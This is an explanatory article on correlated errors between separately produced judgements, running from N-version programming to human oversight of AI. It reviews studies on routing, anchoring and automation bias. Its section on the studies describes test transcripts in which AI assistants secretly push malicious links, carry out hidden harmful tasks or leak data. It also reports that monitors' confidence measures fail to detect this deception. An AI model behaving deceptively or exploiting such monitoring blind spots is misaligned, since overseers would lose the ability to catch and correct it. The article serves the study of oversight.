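In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. Systems with only two versions treat disagreement as a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs helped control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Railway software around Gothenburg turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to test pairs of programs on huge numbers of cases by treating any output on which both agreed as correct, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answers.

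These uses all assume that separately written programs seldom fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

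Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, so the students' shared classrooms do not explain the joint failures.

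Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer tested for only one of these. Knight and Leveson thought the programmers had misunderstood the geometry and the arithmetic in the same ways. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

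The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that multiple versions never help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that when the researchers took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still worse than some single programs.

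In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got a similar result. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, 27 never failed in a million tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again in geometry. Many agents, across different companies' tools and different programming languages, used the circle that passes through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

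Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% of it when all the programs came from the same model.

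Their test for independence is easy to reuse. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂ ÷ *T*. Suppose that on 1,000 settled questions an AI system was wrong 30 times and a human team 150 times. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be 4.5. If the organisation counts 17, the correlation between their errors is about 0.2.

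### Why hard cases defeat both sides

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can still fail together. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of those programs that would fail on it. For any one input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², and:

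average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance adds to that chance, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two programmers can therefore work in complete isolation and still produce correlated failures, because some inputs are harder than others.

The extra term can be very large. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, they fail together 0.37% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often.

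The same mechanism can produce the correlation of 0.2 in the table above without any contact between the team and the AI system. Suppose one question in ten is hard. On hard questions the AI is wrong 25% of the time and the team 65% of the time. On the other questions the AI is wrong about 0.6% of the time and the team about 9%. Within each group of questions, the team's errors are independent of the AI's. The AI is still 97% accurate overall and the team 85%. But of the AI's 300 errors in 10,000 questions, 250 are on hard questions, where the team catches only 35% of them. A manager who took the team's overall accuracy as its detection rate would expect it to catch 255 of the 300 errors, but it would catch about 133.

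Keeping the two sides apart cannot fix this, though it does prevent one side from passing its mistakes to the other. A team that finds different questions hard might help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, published by Littlewood and Miller in 1989, extended the theory to versions produced by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance in the equation above. If the questions the AI tends to get wrong are exactly the ones people find easy, the covariance is negative, and the detection rate will be higher than the team's overall accuracy.

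It would be rash to count on a negative correlation, because Littlewood and colleagues report one only in a rather contrived experiment. They report a positive correlation when Littlewood and Miller applied the model to Knight and Leveson's data. They also warn that a partner with different weaknesses can be a bad choice if it is much less reliable. So people who think differently from the AI system are valuable to a human team only if they are also good at the task.

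### More than two possible answers

With more than two options, both sides can be wrong and still disagree, so the comparison can reveal AI errors even on questions the team also got wrong. In the table's example with a correlation of 0.2, both sides were wrong on 167 questions. If each question instead has four options, and each side picks at random among the three wrong ones, their wrong answers will match only a third of the time. The other 111 cases become disagreements, which raises the detection rate from 44% to 81%.

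Wrong answers are rarely random, though, because some are more tempting than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often than the one time in three expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. If an AI system and a human team chose the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the detection rate in the example would be only 55%.

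Extra options also complicate the arbiter's job. With four options, both sides can be wrong, which can't happen when they disagree on a yes/no question. An arbiter limited to choosing between their answers will sometimes replace one wrong answer with another.

### When separation beats review

Review has a detection rate and a yield as well. Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong AI answer and *f* the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. The detection rate is *d*, and:

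yield = *d*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *a*) + *fa*]

Separate judgement on yes/no questions fits the same formula. If errors are independent, *d* is the team's accuracy, *h*, and *f* is its error rate, 1 − *h*. In the correlated example, *d* is 44% and *f* is about 14%. Separate judgement is clearly better at detecting errors if its *d* is higher and its *f* is lower than review's. Often both will be higher, and then the choice depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are.

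The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs, which are realistic rates for review. At those rates, reviewing 10,000 answers from a 97% accurate AI system would catch 132 errors and raise 970 false alarms. A separate team with 85% accuracy and errors independent of the AI's would catch 255 errors and raise 1,455 false alarms. The separate team would therefore raise about four extra false alarms for each extra error it caught (485 for 123). That is worthwhile if an uncaught error means a missed invasion, but probably not if it means a mislabelled holiday photo.

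With a correlation of 0.2, the same team would catch 133 errors and raise 1,333 false alarms. Review would then be the better choice, because the team would find no more errors than the reviewers, waste more of the arbiter's time, and have to answer every question from scratch.

To put the condition generally, let *D* and *F* be the separate team's rates, *L* the loss avoided by catching an AI error, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *W* the extra work per question that separation requires. If the arbiter settles every dispute correctly, separation is worth its cost when:

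(1 − *a*)(*D* − *d*)*L* > *a*(*F* − *f*)*C* + *W*

This condition gets harder to satisfy as the AI improves. When the AI is 97% accurate, raising the detection rate by one percentage point catches three more errors per 10,000 answers, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds 97 false alarms.

Anchoring is likely to lower both *d* and *f*, since a reviewer who leans towards the AI's answer will accept more of both its errors and its correct answers. Shi and colleagues saw this pattern. With AI assistance, people corrected only about 21% of the model's errors, compared with about 36% without it, but did better on questions the model got right.

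Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, modelled the effect of total anchoring. In their model, an algorithm ranks some options and passes a shortlist to a person, who picks one. If the person ranks the options independently, is as accurate as the algorithm and chooses from a shortlist of two, the pair finds the best option more often than either would alone. But if the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth and departs from it only by accident, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone.

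A reviewer like that rejects right and wrong answers equally often, so *d* equals *f* and the yield is 1 − *a*, the same as from flagging answers at random. Partial anchoring does less damage. In simulations with five options, the person and the algorithm together could still outperform either one alone if the anchoring was fairly weak or the shortlist was short.

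## Experiments comparing separate ratings with AI-assisted ratings

Whether people find more AI errors by judging separately than by reviewing the AI's work depends on how often they are right when the AI is wrong, and on how much seeing some of the AI's work changes that. Much of the earlier research instead measured whether a person and an AI together score higher than either does alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias*, the combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Combinations typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is a concern for overseeing very capable systems.

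An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues looked more encouraging. People who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses 399 of those conversations, all about factual questions. Participants who answered correctly took fewer turns with the model (an average of 4.5, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who never consulted it did best. The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered on their own if they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This evidence is indirect, since harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

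The suggested strategy can produce high scores. If a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer, the pair scores 82%. But the person catches errors only on questions they could have answered alone. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, and the pair's score falls towards the model's.

Researchers can expose this only by scoring people separately on the questions the AI gets wrong. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 do so. Rishub Jain co-led the first and directed the other two, so they are better seen as one research programme than as three independent tests.

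### Fact-checking with and without help

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users and asked whether each was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers. The AI rater, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

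Crowdworkers rated the same sentences without seeing any of this. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), below the AI's 87.7%.

The researchers then tried routing, which means automatically choosing the human or the AI answer for each case, usually based on confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the crowd's vote on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Using the crowd's votes there corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose 0.62 after seeing how various thresholds performed on the same sentences.

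Routing improved the decisions, but it was a weak check on the AI. At 87.7% accuracy, the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The system accepted the other 125 or so, more than half of the AI's errors, without human review because the AI had given those verdicts with higher confidence.

Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They ran ten groups at the same time, nine with some form of assistance and one without, and nobody took part in more than one. Some groups saw only the AI's search results. Others also saw the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence, in various combinations. Here is how individual raters did on the 280 sentences in three of the groups:

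| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure can be calculated from the others in its row.) Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, even though they saw an on-screen warning that the material could be misleading. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not fix this problem.

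Evidence-only assistance (middle row) was the only form that helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. This is probably because the AI can find a useful web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see the page but not the conclusion have to reach their own. Their answers are not fully independent of the AI, since they start by reading a page the AI selected, but this did no measurable harm on these sentences.

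Another group saw two AI write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters relied on the AI too little instead of too much, and scored 64.9%. Many may have ignored the text because they had about twice as much to read as any other group.

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these votes reached 91.3% accuracy overall. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

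A third round makes that explanation more plausible. By then unaided raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences. Routing with their votes reached 90.3%, and adding the AI's evidence made no real difference (90.5%). Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, worse than unaided raters. Showing raters only the evidence may therefore mainly help beginners. An organisation with an experienced team would need to test it on that team before relying on it.

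### A wider range of questions

People with a search engine are well suited to fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions covering fact-checking as well as graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and about 420 crowdworkers supplied at least three unaided answers per question.

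The researchers dropped one set of questions from the routing tests because the model got 98.3% of them right. On the remaining 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of raters 49.9%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so routing could correct far fewer answers than the model got wrong. The best routing methods reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions.

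The study is too small to show whether routing's 0.4-point gain is real. Xu and colleagues estimated its statistical power at 5.4%, so an experiment like it would detect a true gain of that size only about one time in twenty. With the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a false positive almost as often when there is no effect.

The instructions let the "unaided" raters use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Some of their answers may therefore have come partly from a chatbot and could share some of GPT-5-mini's errors.

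The most worrying result came from 306 transcripts in which raters judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In some, a tutor was secretly trying to get a student to click a dangerous link, and in others an office agent was carrying out a hidden harmful task while doing its job. Routing works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A standard test of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On 191 questions drawn from the whole collection, the best confidence measure scored about 80%. On the deception transcripts, every measure the researchers tried scored about 50%, no better than chance. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

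The reference answers may be part of the problem. For the office agents, the researchers labelled a transcript deceptive only if the hidden task had succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed was labelled innocent. Shi and colleagues, who reused these transcripts, read one that the model had called suspicious but the researchers had labelled innocent, and found that the agent had leaked data as the model described. Some of the confident verdicts counted as the model's errors were therefore probably correct.

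Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's own 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. So raters improved mostly by adopting good answers. When the model was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

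In the second, the model split each question into subtasks, answered those it had high confidence in and left the rest to people. This worked well for questions that required several separate look-ups, but failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. For one conversation in which a tutor was pushing a malicious link, the model produced ten subtasks about gardening topics such as weeds and deterring cats, and none about whether the tutor was being deceptive.

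### Safety tasks, with and without the AI's candidate answers

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, with 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's report to its manager is deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers, with three unaided ratings per question and three under each of two kinds of assistance. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the committee's answer. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions.

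The unaided committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The results divide up like this:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Exactly one side was right on 28.2% of the questions, and Sonnet was wrong in 45% of those cases (12.7 out of 28.2). Gemini was wrong in 48% of such cases. The yield would be somewhat higher because it counts every disagreement, and some questions had more than two possible answers. So when a few lay people disagreed with one of these models, the model was only slightly more likely to be right than they were.

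That result partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. To leave room for improvement, they used only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run. They rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model already got 95.8% right. The yield would probably be much lower on work where the AI is that accurate.

The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, far below the 62.5% expected if their errors had been independent. But people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall, yet the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets, so a second AI may find fewer of the first one's mistakes than people do even when it is more accurate than they are.

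These studies come closest to a direct comparison for oversight in a condition where raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Committees corrected about 280 of Sonnet's errors instead of about 500, but they also wrongly departed from a right answer about 190 fewer times, so the two changes nearly offset each other in overall accuracy.

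In the other condition, Gemini split the questions into subtasks and filled in many of the answers itself. With this help, people's overall accuracy rose by two percentage points to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Raters often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. On one set of questions about deception, when the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one. They did not know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they cannot have been deferring to its ranking. Presumably the wrong answer was more tempting or its rationale was more persuasive.

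In one of these questions, an AI trading agent bought shares after getting insider tips and then reported the tips to its manager. The report disclosed the tips, so the reference answer was that it was not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Three other raters saw Sonnet's candidates, which included the claim that the agent was trying to obscure the real basis for the trade. These raters all called the report deceptive, but were less confident than the unaided raters.

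AI assistance can also lead raters to make errors that the AI did not. One question about a Danish film director required raters to work out his birth year from the birth years of two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but raters saw only its answers to some of the subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different subtask answer and arrived at a different wrong director.

### How far to trust the comparison

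The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is large, but Shi and colleagues did not run a randomised trial. They ran the conditions in separate studies in the summer of 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. Only 11 people gave unaided answers about household robots, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. The researchers also don't know how many raters searched the web.

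The assistants were at a disadvantage on two of the datasets because Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people. On one of these, a set of factual questions, the candidate answers lowered committee accuracy by 26 points. Some of that drop probably came from poor suggestions that an assistant with web search would not have made.

Unequal numbers of raters can also distort such comparisons. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues initially had about seven unaided ratings per question and about three assisted ones. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the unaided side looked better for a reason unrelated to AI. The researchers removed the extra ratings before the final analysis. An organisation would make the same mistake if it compared a team of five working separately from the AI to a single AI-assisted reviewer.

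These conditions also differ from ordinary review of a single AI answer. Seeing three candidates might make people more critical, or it might give them more ways to go wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict worked in conditions closer to ordinary review, and their accuracy on the AI's errors fell by a similar amount. That study ran its groups at the same time with no overlap between them. The similar results make it less likely that the fall in the later study came only from differences between groups of raters.

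The experiments in *Confirmation bias* come closer still. In the first, 192 people questioned an older OpenAI model before choosing between two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who only questioned it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the second, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right three-quarters of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of things to investigate, written by GPT-4.

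The freelancers without the list were right 74% of the time and those with it 73%. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The experiments show that review can fail even when people have plenty of time. Neither had a group that gave its final answer without seeing the model's, so they don't show that separate answers would have been better, and on Lojban grammar separate answers might well have been worse.

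Almost everyone in these experiments was a lay person, and experts might do better or worse. Surgeons, for example, would know more of the answers about surgery and might be more willing to overrule an AI. But if they learned from the same textbooks as the AI, their errors might overlap with its errors more than crowdworkers' errors do.

### Why routing recovers so little

An ideal chooser, who always picked the right answer when either the committee or Sonnet had it, would score 78.0%. That total combines all of Sonnet's right answers with the 12.7% of questions that only the committee got right. Actual routing methods scored far lower. The table shows majority-vote results for unaided people. For the safety tasks, it covers only the 3,163 test questions, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

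| Tasks | People | AI | Best routing | Ideal chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Safety tasks, with Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The ideal chooser does so well because it already knows the correct answer. A router has to guess from clues, and each time it picks the human answer it may be correcting an error or introducing one. If *p* is the share of the committee's useful corrections that the router accepts, and *q* is the share of the committee's harmful changes that it also accepts, then with the figures for all 3,957 questions:

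gain over Sonnet alone = 12.7*p* − 15.5*q*

An ideal router would accept every useful correction (*p* = 1) and no harmful changes (*q* = 0). A router that tossed a coin would accept half of each and lose 1.4 points. One that accepted 40% of the useful corrections and 30% of the harmful changes would tell them apart better than chance, but it would gain only 0.4 points. It would reject most of the useful corrections, and new errors would offset most of the benefit from the rest.

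Confidence is too weak a guide to correctness for routing to do much better. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini 68%. The figure was 64% for the committees, whose confidence was measured by agreement among the three raters. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average outcome was 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout.

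Some routers barely used the human answers. The unaided committees correctly answered 418 test questions that Gemini got wrong. One router learned to choose Gemini every time, so it corrected none of these errors. Another sent only 54 questions to people and corrected 15 of the errors. A third chose whichever side was more confident and corrected 86, but it also replaced roughly 60 right answers with wrong ones.

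The missed corrections were concentrated where they would have mattered most, in the tasks about unsafe robot instructions and deception. Three routing methods jointly missed about 59% of the available human corrections on these tasks, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. Repeating a question shows where a model's answers vary, so it doesn't detect mistakes the model makes consistently. On the unsafe instructions, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and this unanimity alone blocked 39 human corrections.

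Another problem with relying on low confidence is that a question that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for people. When Sonnet's five answers to cultural knowledge questions were split, only the committee was right in 33 cases and only Sonnet in 17. Sonnet did better on a set of reasoning puzzles, where the counts were 11 for the committee and 17 for Sonnet. Routing worked better for Jain and colleagues because their AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well and because people's accuracy declined less than the AI's on the sentences it was unsure about. A router needs both conditions, and either may fail to hold on a new task.

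An arbiter who investigates disagreements has an advantage over a router because the arbiter can look for new evidence about who is right. On the 28.2% of questions where exactly one side was right, always siding with Sonnet would be correct 55% of the time. An arbiter who was right in 80% of these cases would raise overall accuracy from 65.3% to about 72%. But none of the three studies had anyone investigate the disagreements this way. They measured how many AI errors separate answers make it possible to catch, and how few of those a router can identify automatically. It is still unknown how many a competent arbiter could catch.

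### Where people beat the model

Arbitrating or routing would be easier if people were reliably better at certain kinds of question. Xu and colleagues read the cases where only one side was right and found some clear patterns. In one set of factual questions, all 12 that only people got right needed a single look-up, while the AI did better on those that chained several facts together. When an assistant had a hidden agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links.

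Those patterns suggest routing questions by subject instead of confidence. Shi and colleagues tried this by writing the earlier findings into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which decided from the question alone whether a person or the AI should answer. The rules drawn from one set of disagreements did not carry over to the next. Compared with using the AI alone, routing raised the score by 4.6 points on one set of deception questions but lowered it by 6.9 points on cultural knowledge. On average, it did about one point worse, a difference small enough to be chance.

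Shi and colleagues found that, on simple household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People also needlessly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet needlessly refused one that people accepted. People were more cautious overall, which helps if the main worry is a robot causing an accident, but is a drawback if the robot keeps refusing harmless tasks such as slicing potatoes.

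People erred in the other direction on the questions about insider trading. Sonnet wrongly accused the agent of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, while people caught none that Sonnet missed. Letting people settle all such disputes because of the 31 cases would mean missing those four reports.

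The clearest pattern came from the questions about cultural knowledge, where raters marked each of four statements true or false. In cases where only Sonnet or only the committee was right, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one statement true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20. A rule that picks the committee's answer in the first case and Sonnet's in the second would settle most of these disputes correctly, but much of its success would come from how the test was built. Exactly one statement is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions, so an answer that marks two true is nearly always wrong. On a test where several statements were often true, this rule could reject correct AI answers in favor of human ones.

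## How seeing an AI's answer changes a person's judgement

In the rating experiments, people corrected fewer of an AI's errors after seeing its candidate answers. Three effects could cause this, and they are easiest to tell apart in the border example.

Anchoring occurs when the AI's answer pulls an analyst's own estimate towards it. An analyst who would have put the chance of an attack at 65% might read the AI's figure of 20% first and write down 45%, even after studying every image. In automation bias, the analyst stops searching too early. An analyst might find the AI's two-page report sensible and never open the image with the tents. In confirmation, the analyst accepts the AI's advice because it matches their own error. An analyst who had already mistaken the field hospital for stores becomes more certain after reading that the AI reached the same conclusion.

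Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from anchoring on it and forces them to do their own search. People and the AI can still make the same mistakes, but the analyst isn't falsely reassured by seeing the AI's answer.

### Weight of advice

To measure anchoring, researchers often ask people for an answer, show them some advice and then ask again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system. When the answers are numbers, the result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

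weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, an AI system estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who adopts it completely scores 1, and someone who moves away from it gets a negative score. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so if the pathologist's first estimate was right, the AI's advice has led them to judge the sample suitable when it has too few.

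Giving an adviser's answer a high weight can be reasonable. If the adviser is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors, moving halfway towards its answer is sensible. People usually move less than halfway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found people moved about 30% of the way on average. For oversight, the worry is that people still give the AI's answer a high weight when it is wrong.

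### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, a ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half the images. The AI was a real detection model that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

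The average weight of advice was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. The AI's advice also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The results at the 25% threshold were less encouraging. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times. The reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all assisted estimates. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter for catching AI errors. Time pressure did not make these new errors more common, with 19 in each condition. They were off by an average of 27.8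 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

Some of the apparent anchoring may be ordinary variation, because no group estimated the images twice without the AI. The researchers also used a version of the weight that ignores direction:

|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

If the pathologist in the example had moved from 20% down to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, the usual weight would be −0.5, but this version gives 0.25. An expert who ignored the AI and gave a slightly different number two weeks later would therefore seem to have relied on the AI a little. The researchers also ran a regression that takes direction into account, which gave the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. But the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are actually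 present, so they would be related even if the expert had never seen the AI's figure.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which appears to analyse the same sessions, tested whether experts relied more on the AI when it confirmed their own mistaken estimates. The analysis used only cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five points off. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and both were too high or both too low, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close to their own mistaken figure (3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24). Time pressure weakened the link between closeness and acceptance, perhaps because hurried experts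 relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the final answer followed. For the close group, but not the other, the researchers also kept only cases where the final answer was wrong in the same direction as the first. Still, the effect is consistent with a study of physicians that they cite, in which almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in that study.

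### When people stop looking

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how 2,784 US crowdworkers checked an AI's work. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves so they could control the errors. They randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would get a bonus. They scored the workers on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

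Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They let more errors through and rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%). The bonus and the quality of the first three figures made no meaningful difference. Workers who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did, although only the 1,230 workers who had taken an earlier survey had attitude scores.

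Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category. But when catching an error required understanding the rules about which emissions count, they caught only 31%.

Every group in this experiment worked with AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. The rule-based errors may have been difficult for anyone. But the result about entering the right figure suggests that separate judgement has an advantage. A reviewer can save work by accepting the AI's answer, whereas a separate team has to find the figure itself whether or not its answer matches the AI's.

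Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, measured the harm separately by comparing participants with their own baseline. Wrong AI advice significantly lowered their accuracy.

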